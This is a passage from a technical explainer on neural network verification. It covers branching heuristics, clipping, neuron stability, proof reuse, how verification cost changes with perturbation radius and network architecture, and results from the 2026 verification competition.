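| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

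FSB explored the fewest branches on all four networks and was fastest on three. It was slowest on the deep network, because its trial splits took longer than exploring the few extra branches would have. The counterexample-guided rule did better than BaBSR on most images for the wide network, but a few very large searches made its mean worse than BaBSR's.

A poor branching rule can make the search vastly larger. When Li and colleagues replaced the weights from the relaxed network with gradients of the real one, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to 310,939 and the time rose from 7 to 212 seconds, even though the network, the images and the initially unstable neurons were the same.

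Li and colleagues also tested a score that includes the errors of the lower lines. On the base network, this score raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 for the images that both versions solved. Nobody has yet compared the counterexample-guided rule directly with two-step lookahead.

### Shrinking the input set after a split

The split on neuron 1 achieved nothing in the two-neuron network because the verifier kept the old limits for neuron 2. *Clip-and-Verify* updates such limits without repeating the whole bound propagation. This technique, called clipping, is built into α,β-CROWN.

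Clipping uses linear constraints on the network's inputs, which come from bounds that bound propagation has already computed. If a split switches a neuron on, its pre-activation z must be at least zero, so the linear upper bound on z must be at least zero too. If the split switches the neuron off, the linear lower bound must be at most zero. For neurons beyond the first layer, these constraints are looser than the split itself, but they never exclude an input that belongs to the subproblem.

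Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying a constraint. A simple formula gives the new end of each coordinate's range. The verifier then evaluates the hidden neurons' stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In the network where a full recomputation took 10 seconds per subproblem, this took 0.3 seconds.

In the two-neuron network, clipping shrinks the input range to [−1, 6] when neuron 1 is on and to [−2, −1] when it is off. This gives neuron 2 the same limits as the hand calculation and closes both subproblems.

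Complete clipping takes longer than relaxed clipping but gives tighter limits, because it keeps the constraint itself instead of only the box around the inputs that satisfy it. In the example with two inputs, relaxed clipping gives an upper limit of −2.7 for z₂, at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5/7. That corner violates the constraint, so complete clipping excludes it and finds the true maximum, −3.

To find this limit, complete clipping adds the constraint to the neuron's linear bound with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for the margin. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, with at most one bend per input coordinate. Sorting the bends finds the best value exactly, without gradient steps. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which always gives a valid limit but may not give the best one.

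Complete clipping is much faster than linear programming. On one ACAS Xu instance, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi took 2.5 seconds to solve the same problems exactly. The clipped limits were off by 0.00085 on average.

When a verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons, it can use the lower bound on the margin to clip the box, removing inputs where the bound is positive. In the two-neuron network at ε = 4, a slope of α = 1 gives f ≥ 0.25x. The minimum of this bound is −0.5, so it can't verify the whole box, but it does verify every positive x, leaving only the range from −2 to 0. Neuron 2 is off in that range, so f is at least 0.5, and the proof is complete without a split. The slope of 0.75 gives a better minimum, −0.25, but its bound is negative everywhere and can't remove any part of the box.

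### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

The first table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. Each cell gives the total number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved. The version with relaxed clipping clips after each split, so that both halves can use the constraint.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping as well |
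|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million; 281 s | 2.56 million; 150 s | 1.53 million; 169 s |
| Control systems (lsnc) | 142 million; 115 s | 66.4 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.44 million; 1,581 s | 2.30 million; 1,166 s | 2.14 million; 2,846 s |

On the control systems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the verification time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but made verification 80% slower. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

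Clipping mattered most on hard instances. One ACAS Xu instance reached the 120-second limit without clipping, but finished in 7 seconds, after 531,381 subproblems, with complete clipping. On the easy instances, complete clipping halved the average number of subproblems, but the time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. One very large problem was to prove the stability of a controller for a small drone. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems, with complete clipping.

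The second table shows results for image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. It lists the average number of subproblems and the average time, without and with clipping, over the images proved robust.

| Networks | Proved robust | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 45.5 → 45.5% | 12,621 → 1,037 | 5.3 → 1.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, mixed training | 42.0 → 43.0% | 6,109 → 4,462 | 4.0 → 4.2 s |
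| CIFAR-10, residual network | 83.3 → 86.1% | 2,106 → 478 | 9.2 → 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 → 63.0% | 1,536 → 153 | 8.2 → 6.6 s |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 → 70.0% | 831 → 188 | 8.7 → 9.5 s |

The first row gives the clearest comparison because both versions proved the same share of images robust. Clipping made the search 12 times smaller and verification about four times faster. In the other rows, the averages with clipping include images that the plain verifier couldn't prove robust. These are probably harder, which may explain why the average time rose on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, up to 84% of the images could be robust, so many remained undecided even with clipping.

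For these classifiers, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons in each layer with the highest BaBSR scores. Clipping all neurons instead of 20 per layer reduced the average number of subproblems on CIFAR-100 from 640 to 521, but raised the time from 24 to 37 seconds. On the network with mixed training, clipping every neuron cut the subproblems by more than two thirds but doubled the time. On the control systems, however, clipping more neurons reduced the time. The best number of neurons to clip therefore depends on how long the clipping takes compared with the time it saves by avoiding subproblems.

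### Looking for neurons that have become stable

A verifier can also search directly for neurons that earlier splits have made stable. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT, in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. Both tools treat choosing whether each neuron is on or off as a logic problem, and learn from failed combinations as modern logic solvers do.

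At selected points in the search, VeriStable uses Gurobi to compute tighter limits on some neurons, given the ones it has already fixed. It picks up to 64 neurons with a limit close to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to make these stable. For each neuron, it starts with the limit nearer to zero and skips the other if the neuron turns out to be stable. In a small example from the paper, a neuron has limits of −0.16 and 0.9. Gurobi raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is always on and the verifier never has to split on it.

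The main test used 51 true properties of digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Duong and colleagues added VeriStable's features one at a time or together.

| Version | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stability checks | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| With parallel search and stability checks | 38 |
| With all three | 48 |

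Stability checks alone helped little, but adding them to the parallel search more than doubled the number of proofs. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons narrow the search tree, so a parallel search can cover more of it at once. The checks took a noticeable share of the running time and usually found few stable neurons, but they found the most near the start of the search, where each stable neuron removes the largest part of the tree.

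α,β-CROWN proved 40 of the same 51 properties, but the selection put it at a disadvantage. Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds.

### Reusing earlier proofs

Verifying one image can involve hundreds of related questions, for example when an attacker may change any small patch of it. A verifier can save work by reusing part of one proof in the next. It stores a template, a set of ranges for the neurons in some layer that guarantees the correct answer. If the ranges for a new question fit inside the template, the network's answer is still correct and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

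Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that unstable neurons limit proof sharing. If a neuron's range in a new question includes values on both sides of zero, its wider range in the template must too. A template that covers many questions must therefore treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. Suppose ten questions each have 20 unstable neurons in a layer of 200. If the same 20 are unstable every time, the template needs only 20 unstable neurons. If no two questions share an unstable neuron, all 200 must be unstable in the template, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

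Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of neurons that are stable across all the questions together. When this share is low, templates are unlikely to save time. A matching template saves only the work in the later layers. In a network with seven layers, a match after the third saves about four-sevenths of the work for that question. If 30% of the questions match, the speedup is at most 1.2, before counting the time to build and check the templates.

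FastCert tries a small sample of questions first and uses templates only where they seem likely to help. It was 1.13 times faster on average than an earlier template method. These results are for incomplete verifiers that compute bounds once, without a search.

A verifier can instead choose splits with a rule learned from the results of earlier splits. Swisa and Katz trained such a rule for Marabou by reinforcement learning, using about 5% of the questions in each of two ACAS Xu test sets. Training took about two hours per set. On the remaining questions, the learned rule reduced the average time by 6% to 56% compared with Marabou's built-in rules. It was the fastest rule in the robustness tests, although one built-in rule needed slightly fewer steps.

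## How cost changes with the perturbation radius

A verifier can also reuse its work when the radius ε changes but the network and image don't. To test this, *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first solved the same problems from scratch at many radii. Because only ε varies, those runs show how verification time depends on it.

### One image at many radii

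The study used three fully connected digit classifiers and ten random test images, leaving out any image that a network misclassified. For each network and image, it tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, in steps of 0.02. It then searched in steps of 0.002, upwards from the largest radius with a proof and downwards from the smallest radius with a counterexample, until a run timed out. Each run had a limit of one hour.

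The solver was SYMPHONY, a free, general-purpose integer-programming tool that can save its search and resume it on a changed problem. It does not run attacks on the network.

| Network | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| Two layers of 256 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| Four layers of 256 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Total | 285 | 36 | 474 | 3 |

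About 59% of the 798 runs timed out. Bosman and colleagues report that timeouts were especially common where the answer changes from a proof to a counterexample. The finer search stopped at the first timeout in each direction, so it added at most two timeouts for each network and image, or 60 in total. So at least 414 timeouts came from the coarse grid, which had at most 600 runs and extended far beyond the radii where proofs succeeded.

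Counterexamples probably exist for many of those timeouts. Most of the runs where the researchers expected a counterexample timed out, and SYMPHONY found none on the deepest network at any radius. The researchers suggest that the lack of attacks explains this.

Reusing a saved search helped most with proofs. On the network with two layers of 256, starting from the search for another proved radius cut the average proof time from 730 to 83 seconds. On the other two networks, starting from a proved radius also solved a total of 170 problems that had timed out. This suggests that nearby radii need much the same splits. When both radii had counterexamples, reuse slowed the search, raising the average time from 142 to 731 seconds.

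### When a first-layer neuron becomes unstable

In the first layer, a simple rule gives the radius at which each neuron becomes unstable. Let z₀ = w·x₀ + b be the neuron's pre-activation at the original image, and S the sum of its absolute weights. The inputs vary independently, so the pre-activation can move by the full εS in either direction and ranges over exactly

z₀ − εS ≤ z ≤ z₀ + εS

This range has zero strictly inside it, which makes the neuron unstable, exactly when

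|w·x₀ + b| < ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Dividing both sides by S shows that the neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds |z₀|/S. It then stays unstable at every larger radius.

Take three neurons with two inputs, centred on x₀ = (0.6, 0.4):

| Pre-activation | z₀ | S | Unstable above | Range at ε = 0.05 | Range at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
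| B: 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.033 | −0.05 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| C: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.55 to −0.45 | −0.7 to −0.3 |

At ε = 0.05 only B is unstable. At ε = 0.2 both A and B are, while C is still always off.

The rule is exact when the input set is the full box. Many verifiers also keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only become lighter. This narrows the range, so some neurons stay stable up to a larger radius than the rule gives.

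### Why later layers destabilise faster

Earlier layers often widen the ranges of the values that later layers receive. Under interval arithmetic, a neuron with S = 2 turns a change of ±ε into ±2ε. If a neuron in the next layer also has S = 2 and all the neurons feeding into it are always on, its range is ±4ε. After five such layers, the range is ±32ε. Real networks don't always widen ranges this quickly, because neurons that are off pass on no change and training can keep the weights small.

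Loose bounds can make a neuron in a later layer appear unstable at radii where it is still stable. Suppose a second-layer neuron D has pre-activation h_A − h_B, where h_A and h_B are the outputs of A and B. At x₀ this equals 0.2. Its true minimum over the box is 0.2 − 3ε for small radii, so D becomes unstable at about ε = 0.067. Interval arithmetic ignores that A and B share their inputs, so it gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 5ε and marks D as unstable from ε = 0.04.

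A larger radius also widens the relaxation of neurons that are already unstable. For a first-layer neuron, the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU is

(r² − z₀²)/(2r), where r = εS

The gap is zero when the neuron is about to become unstable, and it grows steadily as the radius increases. For neuron B, quadrupling the radius from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.2 makes the gap about seven times as large, from 0.042 to 0.29. The bound can therefore keep getting worse after the number of unstable neurons stops rising, as it did in the two-neuron network beyond ε = 3.

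### Below, near and above the robustness limit

More unstable neurons and wider gaps make a proof harder, but a verifier can stop without one if it finds a counterexample. The verifier's running time therefore depends on how ε compares with the image's true robustness limit, the largest radius at which the network still classifies every allowed input correctly.

- Well below the limit, the true minimum margin is comfortably positive and the relaxation is fairly tight. Bounds alone can prove the property, with few splits or none.
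- Near the limit, the true minimum margin is close to zero. Just below it, a proof needs bounds that are almost exact, so the verifier may have to split many times. Just above it, counterexamples exist but may occupy only a tiny part of the box, where an attack can miss them. Timeouts gather here.
- Well above the limit, counterexamples are usually easy to find. An attack can end the run in seconds, even if nearly every neuron is unstable.

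Tjeng and colleagues explain why attacks become more reliable as ε grows further beyond the limit. A PGD attack succeeds if it starts in a region from which its steps lead to a counterexample. When the nearest counterexample is close to the original image, such regions probably fill more of the box, so a random start is more likely to land in one.

Verification time can rise and then fall as ε grows. On one ACAS Xu input, for example, Reluplex found a counterexample much faster than it had proved robustness at half the radius. Time falls only when the solver finds counterexamples quickly. SYMPHONY usually didn't find them quickly, so it continued to time out at large radii.

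If the relaxation is loose, the hard range can start well below the true limit. This happened in the two-neuron network, where the bound became negative although the margin never does. Problems with a radius just below the limit are useful as difficult tests, and Troxell and colleagues create some at 0.999 times the exact limit.

Each image has its own limit, which Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) call the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. On 11 of 12 digit classifiers, the limits were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which a few images have much larger limits than the rest. The same radius may therefore be far below the limit for some images and far above it for others.

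To estimate an image's limit, the study ran several radii in parallel. A proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample also applies at every larger one, so the program could cancel runs that were no longer needed. The radii still being tested get closer to the limit, where runs tend to take longest. Adversarial training generally raised the limits, but it also increased the computation needed to verify the networks.

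A radius that is small for one group of networks can be large for another. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested many published networks at ε = 0.012. Three GPU-based verifiers together found 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples for ReLU digit classifiers, but 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They decided more than 90% of the 2,500 problems in each group.

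### The same network at several radii

Liu and colleagues also verified each of their networks at several radii, using α,β-CROWN, which runs attacks to search for counterexamples. The results below are for a medium-sized CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PGD for ε = 8/255. They cover 200 images, with a limit of 180 seconds each. The last column leaves out images with counterexamples.

| ε | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Survived PGD | Time, all images | Time, proofs and timeouts |
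|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.2 s | 27.5 s |
| 4/255 | 24.1% | 8.0% | 48.5% | 80.4 s | 156.5 s |
| 6/255 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 37.9% | 62.6 s | 175.0 s |
| 8/255 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 28.3% | 43.4 s | 179.6 s |

The average time peaked at 4/255 and then fell by almost half, although nearly all the neurons were unstable by 8/255. It fell because more images had counterexamples that the verifier could find quickly. Among images without a known counterexample, the average time rose almost to the time limit, and deciding them could take much longer than that.

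On a larger network with the same training, the average time fell with each increase in radius, from 113 seconds at 2/255 to 63 seconds at 8/255. α,β-CROWN proved only 9% of the images robust at 2/255, so even the smallest radius tested was too hard for most proofs. On the medium-sized network with consistency training, the average time rose with each increase in radius, from 14 to 45 seconds. About 65% of that network's neurons were still stable at 8/255, compared with 1.2% after PGD training. If the average time for this network peaks, it does so at a larger radius than those tested.

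Proofs can become difficult abruptly as ε grows, as they did for a large digit classifier trained with TRADES. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the share of images proved robust fell from 94.5% to 2.3%, the share of stable neurons fell from 78.4% to 17.2%, and the average time rose from 9 to 112 seconds, close to the 120-second limit. A sudden loss of robustness probably does not explain the drop in proofs, since the share of images that survived the attack fell only from 98.0% to 96.1%. At ε = 0.3, 92.2% still survived the attack, but α,β-CROWN proved none robust, so the average time stayed high, at 108 seconds.

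### Changing more pixels

A perturbation can also grow by affecting more pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who may change up to k pixels to any allowed values. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million sets of three pixels and 316 trillion sets of six.

The first-layer rule has a close equivalent here. Each pixel can push a neuron's pre-activation towards zero by some maximum amount, and the neuron is unstable if the k largest of these amounts add up to more than |z₀|. FocusBranch similarly computes a linear lower bound on the margin, then subtracts the k largest decreases that single pixels can cause.

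If the bound is negative, FocusBranch splits on pixels instead of neurons. One type of split creates a subproblem for each pixel, in which that pixel and at most k − 1 others may change. This usually tightens the bound, because the chosen pixel counts as one of the k changes even if changing it has little effect. Another type uses larger groups of pixels, so that one subproblem covers many combinations. FocusBranch first samples subproblems to estimate which plan will be fastest. If it has fixed all k pixels and the bound is still negative, it solves an integer program.

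The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per proof, with a limit of 30 minutes.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 100%; 0.9 s | 100%; 30.3 s | 87.1%; 188.4 s | 48.3%; 374.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 100%; 8.7 s | 100%; 19.6 s | 100%; 49.4 s | 88.7%; 131.0 s |
| Clothing, convolutional | 100%; 16.6 s | 90.0%; 134.7 s | 59.3%; 304.8 s | 8.5%; 602.3 s |

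On the first network, going from three to six pixels made proofs about 400 times slower, while the number of possible pixel sets grew by a factor of about four million. FocusBranch avoids most of that growth because one bound can cover many sets.

Time rises at every step in these results. Deng and colleagues excluded images with known counterexamples, so the results couldn't have shown time falling because counterexamples were found quickly. The exclusion reduced the number of images tested on the first network from 89 at three pixels to 60 at six. The average times also cover only successful proofs, and leaving out the timeouts makes the growth look smaller than it was.

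Larger perturbations also made it harder to prove global robustness, which covers pairs of nearby inputs throughout the input space instead of only inputs near one image. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the verifier TwoSafe checked this property only where the network's confidence exceeded a threshold. On one benchmark, it proved the property at ε = 0.001 for every threshold from 0.6 upwards, but at ε = 0.01 it ran out of time or memory for thresholds of 0.8 or less.

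### Networks trained for their own radius

Tjeng and colleagues verified four networks that classify digits, with the same architecture and certified training, each at a different radius. The results can look like a radius sweep, but they aren't one because each radius was tested on a different network. The figures in the table are averages per image, except in the last two columns, which give shares of images.

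| ε | Time | Unstable neurons | Rival classes ruled out early | Subproblems | Misclassified | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.52 s | 121 | 6.57 | 1.9 | 1.89% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 7.32 s | 116 | 5.84 | 15.7 | 4.23% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 5.13 s | 151 | 4.57 | 31.6 | 11.40% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 5.07 s | 173 | 2.67 | 57.3 | 26.13% | 48.98% |

The time peaks at ε = 0.2, much as it did at 4/255 on the medium-sized CIFAR-10 network. But each row is for a different network, trained for the radius at which it was verified. Training for a larger radius can keep neurons stable over a larger box, and even at ε = 0.4 fewer than 4% of the 4,804 neurons were unstable. The networks also became less accurate as the radius grew, so fewer images could need a proof. At ε = 0.4, the network misclassified more than a quarter of the unmodified images.

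The number of subproblems rose 30-fold across the series, but the time rose by less than 50%. At ε = 0.1, MIPVerify spent nearly all its time computing bounds, so a few more subproblems added little time. Isolating the effect of the radius would require verifying the same network at all four radii.

The same problem affects the networks trained with the stability penalty. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) lists results for the larger versions of these networks as a baseline for its own networks, which use two-valued neurons. On digits, the average solving time rose from 0.27 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 37 seconds at 0.3, and timeouts rose from none to 24.1%. On CIFAR-10, the average solving time fell from 30 seconds at 2/255 to 20 seconds at 8/255, and timeouts fell from 9.6% to 5.4%. The CIFAR-10 network for the larger radius classified only 42.8%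 of unmodified images correctly, compared with 61.4% for the smaller radius, which left the verifier far fewer images that could need a proof.

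## How cost changes with architecture: the 2026 verification competition

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and added constants). On a benchmark about a controller with 275 parameters, only two of the 13 tools proved anything. Network size is therefore a poor predictor of verification time, which depends more on how many neurons a change to the input can reach and how far errors in the bounds spread.

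### The rules

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes it sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours. A benchmark could have six instances of one hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. In 2026, the limits per instance ranged from 20 seconds to an hour, and two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour cap, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

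Every team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor, and three on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The organisers measured each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjusted its time limits to account for it. Tools received no bonus for speed and no points for instances that timed out. Each benchmark counted equally towards the final score, whether it had 12 instances or 1,080. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same rules for the year before, when seven tools took part.

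α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track and Vibecheck solved 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines familiar methods, including bound propagation, slope tuning, integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. The teams choose their own settings, so the results depend on tuning as well as on the method.

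### Six kinds of image classifier

The table gives the best result on each of six benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues. When all the instances of a benchmark share one time budget, the time limit shown is the average per instance.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed changes | Limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 7 layers of 250 (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | a set around one image | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
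| Convolutional, 4 or 6 layers (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | a tiny camera movement | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Residual (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | a set around one image | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | a set around one image | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Convolutional (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | one pixel up to the whole image | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
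| Vision transformer (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every value by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The last row leaves out ACT, the official winner on that benchmark. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, in about a second each, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

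Excluding instances with known counterexamples, the best tool proved 100% of the properties for VGG-16, 99% for MetaRoom, 86% for TinyImageNet, 76% for CIFAR-100, 62% for the vision transformers and 47% for the fully connected networks. The highest share was for the largest network, VGG-16, and the two lowest were for networks with about a million parameters or fewer.

We can't read these shares as a ranking of architectures, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. The fully connected networks had the shortest time limit. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers removed images that plain bound propagation could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The MetaRoom camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the input sets are very small.

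Difficulty also varies sharply within a benchmark. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck finished nearly all its proofs in 11 to 39 seconds, but no tool could answer the remaining 22 instances within 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the VGG-16 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, while the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds.

### Width

A wider layer has more neurons that can become unstable. Each neuron in the next layer is also more likely to be unstable, because it adds up more uncertain values.

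Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each of which can change by up to ε, and weights of typical size 1/√n. This is a common choice at the start of training, because it keeps pre-activations at about the same size whatever the width. If every change pushes in the same direction, the pre-activation moves by

ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

At ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for a neuron with 100 inputs and 0.2 for one with 400. The pre-activation at the original image doesn't grow in the same way, because its positive and negative terms largely cancel. With more inputs, the range around it is therefore more likely to contain zero. Training can counteract this by shrinking the weights.

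Wider layers also make each bound slower to compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width would multiply the time by eight.

In the CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, extra width more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. Training for the larger radius may have kept most of the added neurons stable, but Ladner and colleagues give no counts of unstable neurons to confirm this. In the benchmark's third pair, trained on TinyImageNet for a radius of 1/255, timeouts rose from 2.36% to 4.01% in the wider network. That network also had slightly more images proved robust, 28.35% instead of 27.81%, partly because it classified more of them correctly.

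### Depth

Depth adds neurons too, but it also affects how accurate the bounds are, because errors in each layer's bounds carry into later layers. Experiments by Salman and colleagues showed this with networks of two and nine layers.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks differ in how much a search can add to the initial bounds. In one of them, safeNLP, the networks classify sentences that another model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and each property requires every point in a box around the reworded versions of a sentence to get the same class. With one hidden layer, the limits l and u on each ReLU's input are exact, so the only error comes from relaxing the unstable neurons. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 161 properties. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662, with a limit of 20 seconds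 per property.

On the seven-layer fully connected image classifiers, SuperSimple proved 21 properties and the best tools proved 25. Searching for up to 30 seconds added only four proofs, although 28 instances were still open. The initial bounds on these networks were usually either good enough or much too loose for a short search to fix. *Clip-and-Verify* points out that the bounds on hidden neurons usually stay fixed during the search, so loose bounds force the search to go deeper.

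Besides the difference in depth between the two benchmarks, the image classifiers have far more neurons and at least 784 inputs instead of 30.

### Convolution

A neuron in a fully connected layer receives every value from the previous layer, while a convolutional neuron receives values from only a small patch of it. The smaller input limits how far the convolutional neuron's pre-activation can move and how many neurons a local change can reach.

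VGG-16 is a standard classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each neuron in its first layer takes input from 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, while a fully connected neuron would use all 150,528 numbers in the image. The layer applies 64 filters at every position, which gives 3.2 million neurons.

Suppose only one pixel may change, and it isn't near the image's edge. It lies inside nine of the 3-by-3 patches, so it affects 9 × 64 = 576 neurons in the first layer. The layer's other 3.2 million neurons have fixed values and can't be unstable. In the second layer, the change reaches 25 positions, or 1,600 neurons. It keeps spreading and can reach every neuron in the fully connected layers at the end, but by then the verifier has treated millions of neurons as constants.

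This advantage disappears if every pixel may change. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, and the three slowest instances are the last three on the list. Ladner and colleagues don't give times by number of pixels, but the instances may well be listed from fewest changeable pixels to most.

Convolution also lets a layer have far more neurons than parameters, because it applies the same filter at every position. The first layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million neurons but only 1,792 parameters. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons and about 103 million parameters, three-quarters of the network's total. Only neurons can be unstable, so this layer adds at most 4,096 unstable neurons despite its many parameters.

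### Residual links

A residual network is built from blocks that add their own input to their result:

y = x + F(x)

A change in x now reaches y along two paths, directly and through F. Interval arithmetic treats the two paths as independent. For example, if x is between −1 and 1 and F(x) = −max(x, 0), the true range of y is −1 to 0, because y equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Interval arithmetic adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of F, −1 to 0, and gets −2 to 1.

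Linear bound propagation keeps x as a variable until the end. The upper line of the triangle gives max(x, 0) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5, which is at least −1. The lower line with slope 1 gives y ≤ x − x = 0. Both bounds are exact, even though the neuron is unstable.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have eight residual blocks, so a change can travel along 2⁸ = 256 combinations of links and blocks. As the verifier works backwards from the output, it adds the coefficients from both paths wherever they meet and continues with a single expression, so it doesn't have to follow each combination separately. The residual links therefore add little work in themselves, but they carry uncertainty, along with any error in the bounds, directly from early blocks to later ones. Tools also need extra code to handle these links. For example, nnenum only gained partial support for them in 2026.

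### Functions with no on and off

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. For each patch, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of one patch with the key of every patch j, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

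sⱼ = q · kⱼ

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

The middle step is called softmax. When the image can change, q, k, p and v are all uncertain, and the network multiplies q by k and p by v. Unlike ReLU, softmax and these products aren't made of two straight pieces, so they have no on or off state, and the definition of an unstable neuron needs to be extended to cover them.

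One way to extend the idea of instability beyond ReLUs is to use the relaxation gap, the largest distance between a function and the linear bounds that enclose it. A ReLU's gap is zero when the neuron is stable and positive when it is unstable, so we can call any function unstable over an input set if its gap isn't zero. By this definition, exponentials and products of two uncertain quantities are unstable at every positive radius because they are curved everywhere. Counting unstable units is then of little use, and the size of the gaps matters more.

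A product shows how this changes the search. Let a lie between 1 and 3 and b between 2 and 4. At a = 2 and b = 3 the product is 6, but the tightest linear bounds allow anything from 5 to 7. In general, the largest error on each side is

½(width of a's range) × ½(width of b's range)

If a larger radius doubles both ranges, the error quadruples. Splitting the range of a in half only halves the error, so a verifier that splits a alone needs seven rounds of halving, or 128 pieces, to bring the error from 1 to below 0.01. Splitting a ReLU once, into two pieces, removes its error completely.

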